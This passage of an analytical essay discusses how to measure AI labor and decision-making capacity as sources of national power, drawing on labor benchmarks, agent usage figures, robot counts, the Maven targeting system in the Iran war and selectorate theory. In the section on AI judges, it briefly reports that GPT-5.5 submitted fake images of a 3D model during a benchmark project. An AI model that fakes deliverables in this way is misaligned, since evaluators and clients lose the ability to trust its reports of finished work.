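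The ECP measures preparation for AI rather than work done by AI, which is a more serious problem for tracking power. If every firm in a country handed half its office work to AI next year, A and C might not change. The AI term also cannot exceed 1, so AI can at most double a country's score. A rich city-state of 1 million people could rent agents that do the work of 10 million, and the formula would add fewer than 1 million. The formula treats AI as a tool that makes people more productive, so it leaves out AI labor that needs almost no people.

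### Real projects and finished work

A more direct approach is to give AI agents real jobs and count how many they finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, mostly from the online marketplace Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and cost $633 on average.

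Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

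| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that created the index with the data company Scale AI, published the July result in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

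Better equipment explains some of the rise. In the July test, according to The Decoder, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would. An employer could provide all of this, so the rate is a fair measure of what AI labor can deliver, though it is less useful for measuring how much the models have improved.

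The rate also doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with people or waiting for results. Every project counts equally, whether it's a $200 logo or a $10,000 engineering model.

Other tests produce very different results. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* compares the index with an OpenAI benchmark of remote work and attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65 percent of the available points. But none of the six models in a November test, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2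 Astra at real work?*. Partial credit is a bad basis for counting labor because a report that is two-thirds right can still be useless to a client.

AI judges are cheaper than human evaluators but not yet accurate enough to replace them. *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), describes the Center for AI Safety's attempt to make this replacement. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

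### Research tasks at OpenAI

Freelance projects come with complete instructions, while most employees' tasks depend on what their colleagues are doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated the share of tasks given by the company's own researchers that its agents finished without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
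| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

Such variation makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose agents always finish 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of tasks and the rest are coding, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent, even though the agents have not improved at either. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise notes that OpenAI's figures could reflect better models, better delegation or both. Either one gives OpenAI more useful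 labor, but only better models would help a company that already delegates well.

### From running time to worker-equivalents

A worker-equivalent is the amount of automated labor that replaces one person's work. The easiest way to estimate it is to measure how long agents run. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, according to the company's September report. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher.

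Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) warns against reading such figures as a measure of productivity. They count hours worked, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds far more to the total than one that finishes a day's work in ten minutes.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If that was the most they would give up, and for the same three months, a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them. Each remaining person is then worth

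10 / 6 = 1.67 people

so the agents add about 0.67 of a worker per person. Running time gives 5.7, more than eight times as much. The survey answer is only an opinion, and people may misjudge how much agents help them, but it at least concerns the value of the work.

Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If people led the other 74 percent, Claude contributed the equivalent of 26/74, or 0.35, of a worker for each human worker. This conversion leaves out the help Claude gave on tasks that people led and the time people spent supervising tasks that Claude led. Claude also produced some of the ratings used to calculate the 26 percent.

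Shin cites Fan and Nguyen's estimate that AI saves labor time worth $2.7 trillion a year worldwide. That equals the work of 45 million workers if a year of work is worth $60,000, and 180 million if it is worth $15,000. An analyst therefore needs to know where AI saved the time to get a useful estimate of the number of workers from a dollar total.

### Subtracting the time people spend checking

All these figures overstate the labor gained if people have to check the AI's work. Suppose a firm gives AI agents 1,000 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. Someone spends an hour checking each result, and staff redo the rejected tasks from scratch. The labor gained is

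Net hours = tasks × (acceptance rate × hours per task − checking hours)

At the 2.5 percent rate of October 2025, the firm spends 1,000 hours on checking and gets 25 usable results, which save 200 hours, for a net loss of 800 hours. At 41.3 percent, the same checking yields 413 usable results, which save 3,304 hours, for a net gain of 2,304 hours.

| Checking time per task | 2.5% accepted | 16.1% accepted | 41.3% accepted |
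|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −300 | +788 | +2,804 |
| 1 hour | −800 | +288 | +2,304 |
| 2 hours | −1,800 | −712 | +1,304 |
| 4 hours | −3,800 | −2,712 | −696 |

The firm breaks even when the acceptance rate equals checking time divided by task time, which is 12.5 percent for an hour's checking. Just above that point, a small rise in the acceptance rate produces a large proportional rise in net labor. Between July and November 2026, the best acceptance rate rose 2.6-fold, but with an hour's checking, net labor rose eightfold, from 288 hours to 2,304. An index based on the acceptance rate alone would miss most of this change.

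A manager who delegated only suitable tasks would do better than the table suggests. If OpenAI's monitoring and coding tasks each took a person three hours and needed an hour's checking, delegating a monitoring task would save 1.4 hours, while delegating a coding task would lose 15 minutes. Rejected work may also contain something useful. But checkers make mistakes. If they missed one in 20 bad results at the 41.3 percent rate, and each miss took an extra 20 hours to fix, the firm would lose nearly 600 of its 2,304 hours.

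Checking time is the least known number in this calculation. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how long a client would need to review the work, and OpenAI's unaided success rate doesn't account for the time researchers spend reading results. A firm could measure checking time by timing its staff as they review a random sample of delegated tasks.

### Chips, electricity and people who still have to eat

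Measures of net resources subtract the cost of keeping a population alive, and automated labor also has upkeep costs. Electricity is a small part of them. OpenAI's ratio of compute to power implies that each H100-equivalent uses about 1.1 kilowatts, which costs 9 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 5 percent of the $1.83 hourly rental price implied by the company's spending on cloud computing. The rest pays mostly for chips, buildings, staff and the supplier's profit. Because the rental price already includes electricity, deducting both would count electricity twice.

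Mazeika and colleagues define autoflation as the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a set of projects when each goes to the cheapest worker able to do it. This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a client has two projects that a person would do for $200 each, and an agent charges $50 per attempt but succeeds at only one. The cost falls from $400 to $250, so autoflation is 37.5 percent. But a client who didn't know in advance which project the agent could do would pay $100 for both attempts and $200 for a person to do the failed project, saving only 25 percent.

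In the July test, each project had a spending limit of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives an upper bound on the average cost per accepted project.

| Model | Limit per project | Automation rate | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 16.1% | $932 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $602 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $794 |

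Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. But if both models had spent up to the limit, each success would have cost one and a half times as much with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8, and more than the $633 average for a professional's work. At November's success rate of 41.3 percent, a $150 limit would lower the maximum cost per success to $363.

The net labor gained from AI agents also depends on local wages. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At that price, the 1,000 tasks in the example would cost $26,540. In a richer country where labor costs $40 an hour, that would pay for 664 hours of human work, so the net gain would fall from 2,304 hours to 1,640. In a poorer country where labor costs $10 an hour, it would pay for 2,654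 hours, and the gain would become a loss of 350 hours.

A country also has to support the people whom AI replaces. Suppose software replaces 1,000 workers who each earn $40,000 a year, and their employer pays a foreign supplier $20,000 a year for each job replaced. The employer saves $20 million a year. If the workers find no other jobs, they lose $40 million a year, so the country is $20 million a year worse off. It produces the same output and has the same people to feed, but now also pays for the software. Power may have shifted toward the employer even though the country has fewer resources. A national total of automated labor would not show either effect, so an index should also report how many of the displaced workers found other work.

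### Robots as labor

Software agents cannot do physical work. The best international data on automating that work come from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts industrial robots, mostly programmable arms in factories. According to its *World Robotics 2025*, factories installed 542,000 of them in 2024, including 295,000 in China and about 34,000 in the United States. China therefore installed almost nine times as many robots as the United States, which had about seven times as much AI compute as China. An index that counted only compute would be misleading about which country was automating its work.

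Country size matters when measuring automated labor, as it does for the CINC. In 2023 China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States had 295, but South Korea had 1,012. This ratio is a better guide to how little a country's factories depend on people, while the total number of robots is a better guide to how much the country can produce.

Robots are also hard to convert into workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that each additional robot in the United States between 1990 and 2007 reduced national employment by about 3.3 workers. At that rate, the roughly 2 million robots operating in China in 2024 would equal fewer than 7 million workers, or less than 1 percent of the country's workforce. But the estimate measures jobs lost rather than work done, and it comes from another country and an earlier generation of machines. For example,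 a robot that does a job too dangerous for people adds labor without replacing anyone. It seems better to report robots separately, by type, until someone has measured their output in hours of human work.

### Whose labor is it?

An index of national power also has to assign automated labor to a country. Suppose a Brazilian law firm rents agents from an American company that runs them on chips in Malaysia. The index could assign their labor to Brazil, where people direct it, to the United States, whose company can withdraw it, or to Malaysia, where it takes place. Human labor rarely raises this problem, because the worker, workplace and employer are usually in the same country.

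Revenue shows who sells AI labor. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about 91 percent of the combined AI revenue of their two companies and China's six leading AI companies. Much of the money comes from customers in other countries.

The United States is far ahead of every other country in AI revenue, but use is spread more widely. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the United States accounts for 21.6 percent of Claude use and India for 7.2 percent. These shares leave out China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Relative to its working-age population, Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as the world average and India about 0.27 times as much, and use generally rose with income. The United States trails several much smaller countries in the share of people using AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, which covers AI products more broadly, estimates that 64 percent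 of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States.

Neither user counts nor revenue come close to measuring labor. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and so does a firm that has automated its accounts department. The Anthropic report found that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface involved handing over whole tasks, compared with about half of the use on its chat site. Analysts could weight use by the human time it replaces, as Anthropic does for its own research, and subtract the time people spend checking the output. They would also have to adjust revenue for prices, since a company that halves its price and sells the same amount of work earns half as much.

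Anthropic showed in 2026 that a supplier can withdraw AI labor at short notice. It launched Claude Fable 5, suspended access to it and the related Mythos 5, and later restored both. 新智元 attributes the interruption to US export controls, which also stopped the July test of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* covered the lifting of the restrictions. A firm in any country that had replaced its staff with Fable 5 would have lost that labor during the suspension. The US government, as well as Anthropic, therefore had the power to withdraw it.

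As with chips, an analyst could separate the labor a country directs from what it would keep if foreign suppliers stopped serving it. Suppose a country gets 10 million net hours a month from AI, 8 million of them from foreign companies and 2 million from downloaded models that run on its own chips. In a dispute with the suppliers' government, it can rely on only the 2 million, plus the work of any former employees who are still available and remember how to do it.

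## Measuring decision-making capacity

AI takes over some decisions, such as which tax return to audit, which patient to treat first or which building to bomb. An organization's decision-making capacity is how many decisions it can prepare, make and carry out in a given time, and how well. It matters for power because a government with plenty of soldiers, chips and money still has to direct them. No single number can measure it, because it depends on the volume, speed and quality of decisions and the number of people needed to carry them out, and some of these can rise while others fall.

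### Volume, speed, quality and people

Volume is the number of decisions an organization completes in a given period, and speed is how long each one takes. A benefits office may finish 1,000 claims a day and still keep every applicant waiting for 90 days. If claims arrive as fast as the office finishes them, then

Claims in progress = claims per day × days per claim

so the office has 90,000 claims in progress. Software that cut the wait to 9 days would reduce this to 9,000, but in the long run the office would still finish 1,000 claims a day, because no more people would be applying.

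Volume also depends on what the analyst treats as one decision. A general who signs a list of 1,000 targets has made one decision if the analyst counts signatures and 1,000 if the analyst counts targets.

Quality is the share of decisions that meet a standard fixed in advance, adjusted for how much harm the wrong ones do. The last quantity is the number of people who could stop a decision by refusing to act, which can be much smaller than the number who work on it.

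These quantities limit one another. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person has to approve each one. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per proposal can approve 72 in a 12-hour shift, so approving all 1,000 takes 14 reviewers. A single reviewer would have about 43 seconds per proposal in the same shift.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the best-documented case of AI speeding up decisions on a large scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted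 communications into one picture of the battlefield. Staff also use it to plan attacks and find the unit best placed to carry them out.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI helped US Central Command, which ran the campaign, cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said that intelligence about threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That is at least 400 times faster, which is very useful to a pilot, but it doesn't mean anyone made 400 times as many decisions.

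The 1,000 targets are also a poor measure of how many decisions Centcom could make in a day. Centcom maintains a target list that the United States has built up over decades, so some of the work behind the first day's targets was done years earlier. The rate fell to an average of about 320 targets a day over the next 37 days. In July, Centcom's commander reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. The number of strikes would then fall even if Centcom could still plan as many as before.

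The strikes also did not settle the war. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. The failure to win shows that an army can make many more decisions without getting the outcome it wants. It does not prove that Centcom lacked decision-making capacity, and to conclude that it did would be to commit the exercise fallacy.

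### Disputed accounts of the Minab strike

One of the first day's targets was a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. By O'Connor's count, the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts are somewhat higher. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the explanations below come mostly from unnamed officials.

The first explanation for the strike on the Iranian school is outdated data. The building had once been part of a military compound. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame the people who compiled the target list. On this account, AI might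 have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

Others blame commanders. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". Both explanations could be true, because commanders could know that a file was old without knowing that the building had become a school.

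A third account gives AI a larger role. Pentagon investigators named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information (also in 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, which is compatible with retired general David Petraeus's stated belief that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

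*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to similar errors before this war, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) replies, in effect, that AI can make an error worse without causing it, because it changes the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

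Old data is the best-supported explanation, since it appears in nearly every account and commercial satellite images had shown the changes for years. The evidence that AI contributed by leaving people less time is weaker. Staff had reviewed the building several times before the war without correcting the database, so a slower campaign might have hit it too.

The reports disagree about what the AI did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says that Claude did not draw up target lists. AI's share of the first day's targeting decisions could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on which report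 is right and what counts as making a decision.

### Why more decisions can mean less capacity

A higher volume of output can hide a loss of quality. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier cited by Air Force Times. At those rates, if a team of analysts identified 100 objects a day and the software identified 1,000, the analysts would get 16 wrong and the software about 400.

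| | Identifications | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Software | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The software gets about seven times as many right and 25 times as many wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct identification is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, the software is better only when

600 − 400c > 84 − 16c

which means that c has to be below about 1.34. For sorting holiday photographs it might be. When a mistake can kill a classroom of children, it certainly is not, unless someone catches the mistakes before anyone acts on them. The 60 percent figure describes an earlier version of the software and the recognition of objects, so it is no guide to how many strikes on Iran were mistaken.

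Evidence on actual harm is scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the US campaign in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's AI in December 2017, and found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. But the number of strikes that used the AI is secret, so a rise in harm could have other causes, such as a change in the type of target.

Measuring the quality of decisions requires checking them afterwards. The US military normally does this in three stages, the last of which is a full review of satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that stage for Minab by early July, although a US official said a separate investigation had replaced it. An organization that skips such reviews can report exactly how many decisions it makes and how fast, without knowing how often they are wrong.

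### Digital governments with fewer visible failures

Civilian governments rarely get the scrutiny that followed Minab. *The Chancellor Trap*, a paper from February 2026, argues that AI could make their failures harder to see while moving control away from the officials who sign decisions. It draws on imperial China, where Tang dynasty court eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Software that ranks documents and drafts memos has a similar role. If approving a polished draft takes a minute and checking the records behind it takes a day, an official can sign every decision while having little influence over most of them.

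The paper tests one implication of this theory on ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. It measures failures with the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported cases of harm or controversy involving AI. It measures digital administration with the United Nations E-Government Development Index, which averages scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital. The paper compares each country with itself over time to avoid confusing the effects of digital administration with those of lasting differences between countries, such as their legal systems.

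A rise of 0.1 in a country's online services score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability that the database recorded any incident there the following year. With only ten countries, the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A second statistical model gave a somewhat clearer result, with the same rise associated with a fall of almost half in the odds of a recorded incident. But that model could use only six countries, because the others had either no recorded incidents in any year or at least one in every year.

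*The Chancellor Trap* acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish a government that hides failures from one that prevents them, since both leave a clean record. It cites the Australian Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both did serious harm for a long time in countries with very high e-government scores. These cases show that a clean record can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens.

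A larger problem is that neither dataset measures what the theory is about. The online services score covers the websites and services a government offers, not whether AI drafts its decisions, and the incident database includes failures by companies as well as governments. So even a much stronger correlation would not show that AI was concealing official mistakes.

E-government indices are limited as measures of decision-making capacity because a country's score goes up when a ministry moves its forms online, even if officials take as long as before to answer and make as many errors. The UN publishes its e-government index only every two years, which is slow for tracking AI.

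Incident data are also better at showing that something happened than why. The entry on Minab in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), consists partly of AI-generated text. It attributes the school bombing to Maven's recommendations, although this was disputed. An analyst who counted such entries would record an AI failure even if that attribution turned out to be wrong.

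### The people who could refuse

A ruler who wants to cancel an election or shoot at protesters normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could remove this check in two ways. A leader with loyal AI systems might no longer need the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could otherwise stage a coup. And if machines do most of the work, fighting and law enforcement, ordinary people lose the influence that comes from being needed.

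A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If an order needs n people, any one of them can stop it, and each refuses independently with probability r, the chance that somebody stops it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 40 percent for ten people, 19 percent for four and 5 percent for one. But people watch what their colleagues do, and a leader can often replace someone who refuses. A large staff is therefore a weaker check than this calculation suggests when everyone is afraid, and a stronger one when the first refusal encourages others.

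Selectorate theory offers a way to connect this argument with existing data. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A ruler with $1 billion to spend can give each member of a coalition of 1,000 $1 million. In a coalition of 10 million, each member would get only $100, so the ruler does better to spend the money on roads, courts and schools that benefit everyone. If AI lets a ruler survive with fewer supporters, the theory predicts that the general public will get less.

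The original measure of coalition size gives a government one point for each of four features: it is not a military regime, its leader does not come to power by inheritance or an unopposed election, the leader's position is open to people outside a ruling family, and stable political groups regularly compete for influence. Dividing the total by four gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Because the measure does not count people, a junta that depends on 50 officers can get the same score as one that depends on 5,000.

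These features also largely define a democracy, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or democracy produces the results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had tried to separate the two statistically by controlling only for the part of democracy that coalition size did not predict. Clarke and Stone showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that effects attributed to coalition size under this method may be due to democracy. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow and colleagues, who had developed the theory, accepted the objection and ran new tests without the method. Coalition size still had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. The theory seems to have held up better than the measure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later built a more detailed measure from the V-Dem project's data on political institutions.

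The main difficulty for tracking AI is that the winning coalition and the staff who carry out a leader's orders are different groups. In a military dictatorship they overlap, because the generals who carry out orders can also depose the ruler. In a democracy, the coalition is millions of voters, most of whom carry out no orders. If an elected president replaced half the army with autonomous weapons, the rules for choosing a leader would stay the same, and so would the original coalition score. But the president would need the cooperation of far fewer people to ignore the next election result.

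AI is unlikely to remove the need for cooperation altogether, because somebody has to run the data centers, repair the machines and supply the chips. Each of ten engineers who can shut down a system may have more leverage than any one of 10,000 soldiers. AI may also help journalists, courts and opposition parties discover what a government is doing. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, though that protects people only if the ruler cannot retrain or replace the model.

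Human staff are also a less reliable check than the argument implies. The Iran campaign still depended on thousands of people who gathered intelligence and compiled target lists, and none of the accounts of Minab mentions anyone refusing to strike it. Many governments have found enough willing officials to commit atrocities. But the check matters most in rare crises like the one in 1991, so it is still valuable even if it fails at other times. The argument is convincing that AI tends to make governments less dependent on their officials and soldiers, but how much less is unknown, and nobody has yet documented a government that AI has freed from this dependence.

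### Deciding with a company's model

When a government replaces officials with a private company's software, the company becomes another party that can refuse. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes on Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), and in March the Pentagon gave it the formal status that secures long-term funding. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven. Segal notes that the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk while the military was using Claude in the war. The government could punish its supplier, but evidently found it hard or undesirable to stop using the model at once.

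A government that rents an AI model can make decisions faster but end up with less capacity of its own. Suppose an agency's 100 officials decide 200 cases a day. The agency rents a model, dismisses 80 officials, and then decides 1,000 cases a day. If the company withdraws the model, the remaining 20 officials can decide 40. As with compute and automated labor, an index should report capacity both with the model and without it. The United States has the laws and money to put pressure on an American company, but a small country renting the same model from abroad has much less legal and financial leverage.

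Dependence on a supplier can also restrain a government. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, a refusal that officials and soldiers might once have made. If a company can block a leader's order, power is less concentrated within the state, but some of it has moved to the company and its unelected managers. A single score for decision-making capacity would not show either change.

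Suppliers can also influence quality. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies, Erfan writes. Centcom also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. These checks could help a great deal if they draw on fresh sources. If software and staff each miss 20 percent of errors independently, only 4 percent get past both, but up to 20 percent may get through if both rely on the same outdated database and miss the same errors.

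### Four indicators and their data

Four indicators would cover much of what a count of decisions leaves out. Public data on them are poor.

| Indicator | Public data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that AI drafts or makes | Lists of AI uses, but not shares | Drafting and deciding are hard to separate |
| Override rate | Very little; results of appeals are a partial substitute | A low rate has two opposite explanations |
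| Staff able to halt an action | No regular series; occasional press reports | People may have the authority and never use it |
| Number of suppliers | Partial, from contract records | Suppliers may not be able to replace one another |

US civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which show that an agency has a tool but not how many of its decisions depend on it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where the stakes are often highest, do not have to publish them. An agency could count the decisions that depend on AI by logging, for each decision, whether AI selected the evidence, drafted the text or acted without a person's approval. *The Chancellor Trap* proposes that the agency also record which documents the software left out.

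The override rate, which is how often people reject the AI's recommendation, is easy to calculate from such a log and easy to misread. Suppose reviewers in two agencies each wrongly reject 1 percent of good recommendations. In the first agency, 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. In the second, 20 percent are wrong and reviewers catch only 20 percent. The override rates are

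0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.0 percent

0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 4.8 percent

These are nearly the same, but errors get through in 1 percent of the first agency's cases and 16 percent of the second's. An agency could tell the difference by planting a few recommendations it knows are wrong, where nobody will act on them, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Minab offers rare evidence about staff able to halt an action. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. According to Bloomberg, Centcom's own team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. Ten people splitting 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift would have had about seven minutes for each. They could only have advised unless they had authority to stop a strike.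 An index should therefore count the people with that authority and record how often they use it.

The number of suppliers is the easiest of the four to find, and also misleading on its own. Maven, Claude and Lattice, a system from the defense company Anduril that combines sensor data, came from three companies, but each did a different job. If a process needs all three and each has a 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is

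1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent

If any one of the three suppliers could run the whole service, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing the service would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The useful figure is the number of suppliers that could take over each task within, say, a month. Contract records don't include this number, so a government would have to test it by switching a supplier off.

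## Existing AI indices and a trial calculation

Several organizations already publish AI indices, usually once a year. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* compares nine of them, which use from 12 to 122 indicators. Most measure a country's AI activity, its readiness to use AI, or how responsibly it governs AI. A country could score well on all of these without gaining power over anyone, so the indices are more useful here as examples of how to build a measure than as measures of power.

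### Who leads depends on what counts

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The tool uses 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars, and puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 by the min-max method. Each pillar's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and a country's overall score is a weighted average of its pillar scores. Four senior members of the team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their choices. In 2023 the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom, in third place, 27.21.

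The indicators include private investment, patents and notable AI models, but also mentions of AI in parliaments and the tone of social media posts. The infrastructure pillar covers semiconductor exports, supercomputers and internet speed, but does not count AI chips. When the tool adjusts for population, Luxembourg comes first and the United States third. Few people would call Luxembourg the world's leading AI power, though the ranking may be fair as a measure of activity per person.

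A Chinese state institute and Peking University publish a similar index of 46 countries. The American lead is smaller there, at 78.44 to 60.49 in the latest edition (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). The gap is also moving in opposite directions in the two indices.

| American lead over China, in points | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's tool | 29.9 | 41.7 |
| Chinese institute's index | 22.0 | 20.0 |

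The Stanford figure for 2024 comes from scores of 78.60 and 36.95 in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Part of the increase may be artificial, because Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, changed the set of indicators for that release. Even so, the two indices lead to opposite conclusions about whether China was catching up.

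A third ranking puts China first and the United States tenth. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the telecommunications trade press, gives equal weight to six components: governance, utilities, connectivity, AI and compute, the use of AI in production, and control over critical systems during a disruption. China scores 96.0 and the United States 88.7. American strength in models and data centers counts only toward the AI and compute component, while heavy use of factory robots raises the scores of China, South Korea and Germany for the use of AI in production.

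Fierce Network also tried other weights. The United States rose to third when AI and compute counted for more, and fell to eleventh when physical infrastructure counted for more. It didn't come first in any of the published variants, so the choice of components mattered more than the weights. Many of the underlying scores are judgments rather than statistics, and Fierce Network warns against reading much into small differences. Only 0.3 points separate France in ninth place from Norway in eleventh. The contrast with Stanford's tool is still informative, because the two rankings have different leaders but may not conflict on any fact.

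### Readiness and wealth

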